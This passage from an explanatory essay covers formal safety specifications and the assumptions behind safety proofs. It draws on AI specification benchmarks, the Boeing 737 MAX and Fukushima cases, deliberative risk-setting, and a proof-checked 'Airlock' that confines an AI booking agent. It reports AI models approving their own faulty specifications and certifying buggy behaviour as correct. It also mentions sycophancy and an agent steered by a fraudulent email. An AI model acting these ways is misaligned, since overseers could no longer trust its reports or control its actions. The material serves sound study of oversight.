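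The method can't find a requirement that every candidate lacks. If the software compared only "in order" with "also the same length", it might show the user an empty list as a possible output. The user would reject it, and the software would choose the second specification, which accepts 0, 0, 0.

### AI models as authors of specifications

Several groups have measured whether AI models can turn plain language into faithful specifications, separately from whether they can prove anything. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. An AI agent read each problem in English and wrote a formal specification of the valid inputs and correct outputs for Verus, a verifier for the language Rust. The researchers then turned each specification into a program and ran it on test cases. The program had to accept every valid input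 and correct output, and reject every invalid input and wrong output. Many of the cases came from "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote faithful specifications for 77.8 per cent of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex for 57.8 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1 per cent. Three open-weight models scored between 21 and 26 per cent. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

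Comparisons within the study may stay relevant for longer. GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6 per cent if the researchers had checked only whether its specifications accepted what they should. Almost 19 points of that would have come from specifications that also accepted something wrong. Of 187 problems for which the model had written an incorrect specification, it could solve 153 in Python. Evidently, a model that can solve a problem can't always specify what counts as a correct solution, though part of the gap may arise because models are trained on far more Python than Verus.

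How specifications are judged greatly affects their scores. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 164 short programming tasks. A specification passed only if an AI prover could prove that it accepted each of hundreds of correct examples. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 28 per cent. The same prover could confirm all the correct examples for only 30 per cent of the specifications that experts wrote by hand, so the model's low score reflects the limits of the prover at least as much as the quality of the specifications.

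An engineer may ask an AI model to write a specification for an existing program that might be faulty. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models 903 faulty C programs, each with a plain-language requirement, without mentioning the faults. Only about a quarter of the programs received a specification that clearly matched the requirement. This may be an underestimate, because the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and couldn't classify many of GPT-5.5's more complicated specifications.

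The verifier accepted 33 of the faulty programs under GPT-5.5's specifications. Six of those specifications were too weak to expose the fault, and the other 27 described the faulty behaviour as if it were correct. An AI model that studied a system before writing its safety specification could likewise describe unsafe behaviour as correct. The proof would then confirm that the system behaves as it already does, without showing that this behaviour is safe.

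A world model must describe a whole system, including how it changes from step to step. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could write such descriptions in TLA+, a language engineers use for distributed systems. A model checker then examined every state the described system could reach. Of 300 attempts by three leading models from 2025, 10 per cent passed. Many failed only because they used different names from the reference files, and the pass rate rose to 18.7 per cent when the researchers supplied the names.

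Of the 30 descriptions that passed without this help, 18 contained little information about the system. In nine of these 18, the system never left its starting state. For the other nine, the checker tested only that each variable held the right kind of value. Without these 18, the pass rate falls from 10 to 4 per cent.

Bisharat and colleagues also report a rate of 1.7 per cent, but it is hard to interpret. They replaced the safety property in each description with the word TRUE and counted a pass as meaningful only if the checker then reported a failure. TRUE always holds, so this replacement can't create a violation. Any failure must have another cause, such as another part of the description using the property's definition.

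*SpecGuardBench* (2026) reports on a task closer to runtime monitoring. Four coding agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, turned plain-language specifications into automatic checks on programs. The checks were faithful on 45 to 63 per cent of 291 tasks. The checks missed a violation on 18 to 35 per cent and rejected a correct program on 15 to 27 per cent. False alarms are a safety problem too, since a warehouse manager may switch off a monitor that keeps stopping the robot for no reason.

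### AI models as auditors

An AI model could also judge specifications, a task Siu's participants found difficult. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Codex to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 (about 26 per cent) of the 191 that had failed a concrete test.

Amster and colleagues thought that reading "sort a list" first biases a model toward judging that the formula describes sorting. They therefore had one model translate the formal text into English without seeing the requirement, and another compare the translation with the requirement. In the sorting example, the translation would mention only ascending order, so the missing items would be easier to notice.

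The researchers tested this on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal texts in four languages. They scored each setup by averaging the share of faithful texts that the judge accepted and the share of faulty ones that it rejected. A single model that saw both the requirement and the formal text scored 80 to 84 per cent, depending on the language, while the pair of models scored 88 to 93 per cent. When the translator was also shown the requirement, the share of faulty texts that the judge rejected fell by 6 to 9 percentage points. Both AI models and people therefore seem to lean towards approval, though perhaps for different reasons. Human auditors could try the same procedure by writing down what a formula means before they read what its author wanted.

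The strongest judge in the study, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 91 to 95 per cent on its own and gained less than 4 points from a version of the two-step method. The advantage of splitting the work may therefore shrink as models improve. The test was also fairly easy, because most of the faulty texts in two of the four languages stated the opposite of the requirement.

All these scores depend on an answer key, which can be wrong. Nair and colleagues found a faulty reference specification for the area of a triangle in CLEVER, a benchmark for verified code. A misplaced condition means it constrains the result only when the base is zero, so it accepts an area of 999 for a base of 2 and a height of 3. Amster and colleagues report that the developers of another benchmark reviewed their own specifications and found about a tenth too weak and a further sixth badly translated. A faulty definition of harm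 would be much harder to spot, because people agree less about harm than about the area of a triangle.

### From small worlds to a warehouse

There has been less work on whether people and AI models can learn an accurate world model. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) describes an experiment in which 517 people and five leading AI models of the time explored small grid worlds without knowing the rules. They then had to use what they had learned to fill in a hidden part of a scene, plan a route to a goal, or notice that a rule had changed. The last of these tasks is the most like the robot's on a freshly mopped floor. The people did better than the AI models.

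The researchers could score every answer because they had written the rules of each world themselves. Every answer can also be scored in the sorting example and the contest problems, but nobody can do this for a real warehouse. Researchers could partly measure how well auditors do there by planting false premises in a model of the warehouse and counting how many the auditors find. The result would apply only to the kinds of error that the researchers had thought of planting.

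Some of the automatic checks also work on premises about the world. An engineer can change the braking rate in the robot's proof and rerun the verifier to see how much the proof depends on it. But the engineer has to go to the warehouse to find out whether the floor is wet.

Concrete cases could help with definitions of safety. Most people who saw a drawing of the robot's plank hitting a worker would immediately object. But software that generates cases by comparing candidate specifications would produce this drawing only if one of the candidates mentioned the robot's load.

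## Who chooses the assumptions and who answers for them

A drawing of the robot's plank hitting a worker can lead to a new definition of a collision only if somebody with authority over the specification sees it and agrees. That could be an engineer at the company that makes the robot, a government inspector or the workers. They know different things, and some of them would save money if the definition stayed as it was.

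### Facts and acceptable risks

Some assumptions behind a safety proof are factual, such as "the floor allows braking at 1 m/s² or more", and measurements can support or refute them. Others are value judgements, such as "one injury in ten million hours is acceptable", which measuring the floor cannot support or refute. An engineer's knowledge of brakes is a good reason to trust her on the braking assumption, but not on what injury rate is acceptable.

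A factual axiom can hide a value judgement. At 2 m/s, the warehouse robot needs a braking rate of about 1.82 m/s² to stop in time. Suppose an engineer finds that the floor is too slippery for this on one day in a thousand, but still writes the axiom "the floor allows braking at 2 m/s²". She has decided that the slippery days don't matter, but a reader of the proof sees only a claim about friction. If she includes those days in the world model instead, the proof fails unless the specification permits that much risk, so somebody has to set the limit openly.

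*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) bases its scheme for certifying AI systems on this separation. The scheme starts with a public decision on δ, the acceptable failure rate. The paper would not leave this decision to engineers or to companies that certify themselves. No major jurisdiction has made such a decision. In aviation, experts set the limit of one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours by consensus. In emergency medicine, people have mostly acted on instinct, so there is no agreed failure rate to copy and no accident record from which to derive one.

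Defining harm is also largely a value judgment. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that mathematics alone cannot remove the vagueness from debates about what counts as safe. They call for deliberation about the politics of developing a system and the setting in which people will use it.

### Six candidates

| Who might choose | What they know | What they gain from a convenient assumption | Who can challenge them |
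|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The machine, including unpublished test results | An earlier and cheaper release | Regulators, customers and courts, if they can see the assumption |
| Domain experts | The floor, the power grid or the disease | Often little, unless the developer pays them | Other experts |
| Regulator | How similar machines failed at other companies | Less work and fewer disputes with industry | Courts, legislators and accident investigators |
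| Parties to an agreement | What they want from each other | A cheaper deal, with some of the harm falling on outsiders | Each other, before they sign |
| The public | Which risks people will put up with | Cheaper services, if a minority bears the risk | The minority, if the rules give it a veto or a court |
| AI system that drafts for human approval | A vast amount of text, but little about a particular site | A finished proof, if its training rewarded finished proofs | The people who approve the draft |

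The developer usually knows the most about the system and has the most to gain. AI developers currently also set most of their own limits. In the Seoul Commitments of 2024, leading companies agreed to name the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that the companies chose these thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification, and that the thresholds don't all cover the same risks.

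*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0 per cent for how it set its risk tolerance. The reviewers found no sign that it had consulted the public or a regulator, or compared its limits with those of other industries. One of the developer's warning signs was a score above 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming skill, and the reviewers could see no reason for that choice. These grades are based on what a company has published. They are good evidence about its procedure, but they don't show whether its limits are sensible, since a company could choose a good limit by luck or a bad one after wide consultation.

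Outside experts are better judges of factual assumptions, provided they have access to the site and the test results. Without access, they can't attack an assumption the way cryptographers attacked the candidates in NIST's contests. A regulator can demand access, but it still learns about a new machine mainly from the company that built it.

AI systems can draft assumptions far faster than people can. But in experiments, people tended to approve faulty specifications, and AI models sometimes wrote specifications that treated a program's fault as correct behaviour. A person's signature on such a draft therefore gives little assurance unless they can explain what the draft assumes. The law generally doesn't treat an AI system as a person that can be held responsible for a mistake, so responsibility has to fall on the people and companies behind it.

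No single group is well placed to choose all the assumptions. The developer should have to state the factual ones, because nobody else knows the system as well. People who don't profit from selling the system should test them. The people who will be exposed to the risk, or a public body that answers to them, should decide how much risk is acceptable.

### The pilots Boeing assumed

Dalrymple and colleagues want the developers of dangerous AI systems to have to show that the systems are safe. They point out that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices already face rigorous certification. Aircraft makers state their assumptions in safety assessments, which a regulator can reject. The Boeing 737 MAX went through this process, but two of the planes crashed because of an assumption about pilots.

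The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing's engineers assumed that if it activated by mistake, pilots would notice at once and correct the problem with controls they already knew. According to a US House Transportation Committee investigation (2020), Boeing expected this to take about four seconds. It therefore rated a mistaken activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The certification rules allow a single fault to cause a major failure but not a catastrophic one, so the assumption about pilots also made the single sensor acceptable.

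A false sensor reading repeatedly activated MCAS on two flights, one off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and one in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019. The pilots lost control, and all 346 people on board died.

In a September 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's assumption about how pilots would react to MCAS. Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by making the tail surface move as MCAS would, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause this. In the accidents, the failed sensor also made the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The pilots had to make sense of several apparent problems at once, and they did not react as Boeing had assumed.

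Boeing set the assumption. It told the NTSB that it used the same one for all its models and that the assumption was consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA accepted it. Boeing employees authorised to act on the FAA's behalf did much of the agency's certification work. House investigators found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had described the result as catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. The company also had a financial reason to treat MCAS as unremarkable, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if MAX pilots needed simulator training. The assumption depended on how pilots responded, but their manuals didn't explain MCAS.

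A rough calculation shows how much depended on the crew's response. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 flight hours, and one crew in a hundred fails to recover. The result would be one crash every 10 million flight hours, a hundred times the limit for catastrophic failures. Meeting the limit would require that no more than one crew in 10,000 fail to recover. By the 3/n rule, Boeing would have needed about 30,000 simulator sessions without a failure to support that figure.

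The FAA itself assumed that one crew in a hundred would fail when it analysed the risk in December 2018, after the first 737 MAX crash. It estimated that about 15 more fatal crashes would occur over the life of the fleet if nobody changed the software, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The estimate was a factual claim, but letting the aircraft fly was a decision about how much risk was acceptable in the meantime, and the passengers had no part in that decision.

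The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Boeing should reassess the MAX, considering every alert pilots might face when something fails, and redesign the aircraft or the training where real pilots might not behave as assumed. Other makers of large passenger aircraft should do the same. The FAA should also work with specialists in human performance on methods for testing such assumptions, then write those methods into its rules. Other recommendations covered cockpit displays that help pilots work out which problem to deal with first. The NTSB wanted evidence from realistic conditions to support Boeing's assumptions about pilots, but it did not ask Boeing to stop making them, since designing any piloted aircraft requires some.

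The investigations revealed in unusual detail who made this assumption and who let it pass. Outsiders know much less about how many false assumptions the FAA has caught, because hardly anyone investigates a certification that went well. Investigation records are therefore better evidence of how a procedure works than of how many accidents it prevents.

### Arguing about numbers in nuclear safety

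Since the 1970s, nuclear engineers have used probabilistic safety assessment to argue about assumptions in public. The analyst lists events that could start an accident, then the safety systems that would have to fail before the reactor core was damaged, and multiplies the probabilities. Suppose a plant loses power from the grid once in 20 years, and each of its two emergency diesel generators fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the generators fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 attempts, and the plant loses all power once in 200,000 years. If whatever stops one generator always stops the other, the plant loses all power once in 2,000 years.

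The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the first large study of this kind, which Norman Rasmussen directed for the US government, had little evidence on which of these cases was closer to the truth, so for some systems it took the geometric mean of the two extremes. In the example, this gives a probability of √(0.0001 × 0.01) = 0.001 that both generators fail, or a total loss of power once in 20,000 years.

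Because the study had published its method, others could attack this step. In 1978, a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis called the step arbitrary and concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) announced that it no longer considered the study's estimate of the overall risk reliable, but it continued to use the general approach.

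Analysts now usually use operating records to estimate the share of failures that hit both generators together. If the share is a tenth, the probability that both generators fail is about 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, plus a little for separate failures that coincide. This happens to be almost the same number as before, but a critic can now examine the records behind it, whereas the geometric mean had no evidence to examine.

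In the United States, a plant operator who wants to use such an assessment to support a request to the NRC has to document its key assumptions and have other specialists review it. The operator should also show how the result changes under reasonable alternatives. The NRC's benchmark for acceptable risk is one damaged core in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, so an operator can't make a plant look acceptable by choosing a laxer limit. A developer of AI systems could follow the same routine, which for the robot would mean reporting how the guarantee changes if the floor is wetter than expected.

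A regulator can challenge only what it knows about. In 2008, calculations for TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, suggested that a tsunami of up to 15.7 m could reach the site, which was protected against waves of about 6 m. TEPCO asked for more research and did not give the regulator the figure until March 7, 2011. Four days later, a tsunami of about 14 m flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

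### Settling risk by deliberation

Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave the criteria for acceptable risk to collective deliberation. They mention a societal risk curve as one possible result, which limits how often events of each size may happen. For example, a city might accept an accident with one death every ten years, but one with a hundred deaths only every 100,000 years. Such a curve would fix a flaw in the specification Dalrymple offered as an illustration in 2024, which treated one victim the same as a thousand.

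The argument for deliberation is strong for questions of value, because a company that sells robots benefits from a lax limit while the workers bear the injuries. Deliberation is a poor way to settle facts, such as how slippery a wet floor is, because a vote doesn't change them. It also needs a rule for turning many opinions into one decision, and choosing that rule is itself a value judgement. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several such rules, including seeking consensus, giving everyone equal weight and doing the best for whoever fares worst. It recommends that researchers report who defined each safety constraint and whether the constraint suppresses the views of some groups more than others.

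Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study such rules mathematically in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* They ask which options a society should consent to, given which options each person approves of and how they rank them. In their view, an option should fail if too few people approve of it, if it disproportionately disadvantages a minority, or if a clearly better one is available.

Suppose ten workers consider four speed limits for the robot: 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 m/s. Seven of them work behind a barrier and approve all four. The other three work in the aisles, approve only the lowest, and like each limit less than the one below it. If an option needs only a majority, all four pass. Dong and colleagues' basic rule for protecting minorities lets a group that makes up a share g of the voters block an option if

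- none of its members approves the option, and
- they all prefer more than 1 − g of the options to it.

The aisle workers are 30 per cent of the voters, so to block a limit they must prefer more than 70 per cent of the options to it. They can block 2 m/s, because they prefer three of the four limits, or 75 per cent, to it, but they can't block 1.5 m/s, because they prefer only half of the options to it.

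The result depends on the list of options. If a manager adds a limit of 10 m/s, which nobody wants, the aisle workers prefer only three of five options, or 60 per cent, to 2 m/s. They then lose their veto over 2 m/s, although nobody has changed their mind. Whoever writes the list therefore has considerable power under this rule, and a public vote on safety specifications would need some control over who writes the list.

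Dong and colleagues prefer a refined version in which a minority's power to block an option depends on how many people approve of that option. They tested various rules on five datasets, including political elections and moral dilemmas. Rules that can violate one of their principles in theory also violated it on the real data. This result helps in choosing a rule, but it doesn't show that people would accept the outcome or that fewer people would be harmed.

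The paper grew out of the Safeguarded AI programme that Dalrymple started. ARIA (2024) offered £3.4 million for up to 18 months of work on social and governance questions, including how people could deliberate about safety specifications and risk thresholds. It funded six teams, including one on social choice led by Markus Brill, one of Dong's co-authors. Others worked on AI systems that follow the law, formal models of society, the governance of AI companies, and verifying a system's safety without exposing private data.

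The sixth team, from the AI & Democracy Foundation, is designing a process for writing safety specifications by deliberation. In related work, the foundation explores a kind of case law, in which members of the public judge concrete cases and their judgements guide an AI system. This fits the experiments on specifications, where concrete cases exposed mistakes that were hard to see in formulas. The foundation has not yet reported results. ARIA had planned a second phase, with another £1 million, to evaluate how Safeguarded AI systems affect society. Such a study could provide evidence about effects, which the descriptions of the six projects cannot do because they cover only plans.

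AI tools might make large deliberations cheaper, but Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that the gains will stay partial and fragile without institutions to support them. Public bodies would need, for example, safeguards that preserve minority voices and staff who understand AI.

Even a fair procedure can produce a specification that people regret. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore separates validation, which means checking whether the specified properties are desirable, from verification, which means checking whether the system has them. More than 100 contributors updated this agenda in 2026 and kept the distinction. They prioritized specification and validation methods that prevent and measure sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to affirm users' harmful beliefs. If the specification is that users rate the answers highly, a sycophantic model may easily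 pass verification. Somebody should notice during validation that high ratings are the wrong requirement.

### A contract with an AI agent

Two parties who want to do business don't have to wait for society to agree. They can choose the assumptions between themselves, and in October 2026 Ciliberto and colleagues worked out in detail how they might do it. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The contract sets these terms:

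- The agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees.
- It may send the passport only to the consulate.
- It may book only hotels with a rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The agency receives €300 once the rooms are booked and the consulate has granted the visa. If that hasn't happened within 30 days, the family gets the €300 back.

The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the passport and the €300. Before each action, the agent must supply a proof that the action keeps to the terms. The proof must cover every situation that fits what the agent can see and every result that the tool's description allows. It must also show that the description allows at least one result, because otherwise an action that the description doesn't cover would pass vacuously.

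If the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission but has a rating of 5, the Airlock refuses because no proof exists. It also refuses if a fraudulent email persuades the agent to send the passport to a stranger. The agent is otherwise free to plan. A fixed limit of €600 a night would keep the trip within budget, but it would forbid one night at €900 and two at €500, which cost only €1,900 in total. The Airlock allows these bookings because the agent can prove that the total stays within €2,000.

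The guarantee depends on seven assumptions.

| | In plain words | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A1, sound checking | The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
| A2, coverage | Each tool's description includes everything that can happen to the records while the tool runs | A booking tool records a higher price than its description allows |
| A3, initialization and control | The Airlock's own routine starts the contract only when the terms hold, and keeps them true between the agent's actions | The routine waits too long and misses the deadline |
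| A4, execution integrity | The Airlock runs as designed | It checks a proof about one hotel and books another |
| A5, fidelity | The records keep describing the real situation truly | The payment company charges a fee that the records don't include |
| A6, adequacy | If the records meet the terms, the family has what it wanted | The terms don't mention where the hotels are |
| A7, isolation | The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent also has the password to the family's email |

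The table lists A6 as failing for the example as written, which would allow three highly rated hotels in three different countries.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that under these assumptions the family is protected from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent does. They have also formalised the work in Lean. None of the assumptions requires the agent to be honest or competent. Isolation is especially useful because it lets engineers establish coverage and fidelity with the agent switched off, and they don't have to do so again when the agency changes to another AI model.

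### The payment ledger

Fidelity failed when the warehouse robot rolled into a puddle, and adequacy failed when its plank hit a worker. The contract requires fidelity to hold from the start and at every moment while a tool runs, not only after it finishes.

For the family's budget, the Airlock keeps a ledger. Before each payment j, it reserves an amount rⱼ. It then asks the payment company for a virtual card with a limit uⱼ, and the hotel charges an amount aⱼ to the card. The ledger describes the situation truly if, for every payment,

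aⱼ ≤ uⱼ ≤ rⱼ.

The terms require the reservations to total at most €2,000, and the family is safe if the charges also stay within that limit. Adequacy follows by adding up the inequalities, since the charges can't exceed the reservations. Fidelity depends partly on the order of events. If the Airlock entered a payment only when the receipt arrived, a hotel could charge €900 while the ledger still showed nothing.

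Ciliberto and colleagues distinguish four ways to treat an assumption, and the ledger can illustrate all of them. The first is to prove it. An engineer can prove that the program reserves the money before it requests the card, though this proof will also depend on assumptions about the computer's storage.

Nobody in the family can prove that the payment company respects its limits, so someone must be responsible for that assumption. The company promises never to charge more than a card's limit, provides evidence that its systems enforce the limit, and answers for any failure. The operator of the Airlock likewise promises to keep the payment credentials away from everybody else.

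Mitigation makes a failure less likely or less harmful. The Airlock could compare its ledger with the company's statements and refund any overcharge from a reserve fund. The refund would come after the breach, so it wouldn't restore the guarantee that the family would never pay more than €2,000.

The parties have to accept the remaining risk. For instance, they can agree that an AI model with a fixed prompt will rate the hotels, and that its ratings count as true under the contract. A hotel might then tailor its description to get a high rating from the model. The family can test the model on difficult cases before signing, but eventually it has to either accept that the model may be wrong or book the hotels itself.

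Sorting Boeing's assumption the same way shows that it had little support. Nobody had proved that pilots would respond within about four seconds, and the tests left out most of what pilots would see and hear. The responsibility fell on crews whose manuals didn't explain the system. Passengers carried the remaining risk without agreeing to it.

### Responsibility without evidence, and people without a say

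Naming someone responsible for each assumption lets people know whom to ask and whom to sue, but as Ciliberto and colleagues stress, it doesn't replace evidence that the assumption is true. Suppose the payment company has accepted responsibility for its limits, but adds a 10 per cent fee to every charge. The three nights then cost €2,090 instead of €1,900, which puts the family €90 over budget even though every proof the agent supplied was valid. If the parties had checked the company's actual charges before signing, the Airlock could have reserved an extra 10 per cent for each payment. It would then have refused the third booking, because the reservations would have totalled €2,090.

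Ciliberto and colleagues haven't yet tested whether ordinary people can write such contracts, or whether agents can find the proofs quickly enough. They suggest that AI systems could draft the terms and show the parties cases that meet every term but nobody would want, such as a flight and a hotel on different dates. This could help with honest mistakes, but it is less certain to help when one side proposes terms that subtly favour itself, especially if that side also supplies the AI system that explains them.

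People outside the agreement have no say in it. Two hotels could bind their agents never to undercut each other's prices. The proofs would be valid and both hotels would be content, but their guests would pay more. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that some contracts should require disclosure or additional approval, but they leave open who should decide which agreements to permit. Likewise, the warehouse owner and the robot's maker could agree on a collision rate, prove that the robot meets it and divide the responsibility fairly between them without asking the people who work in the aisles.
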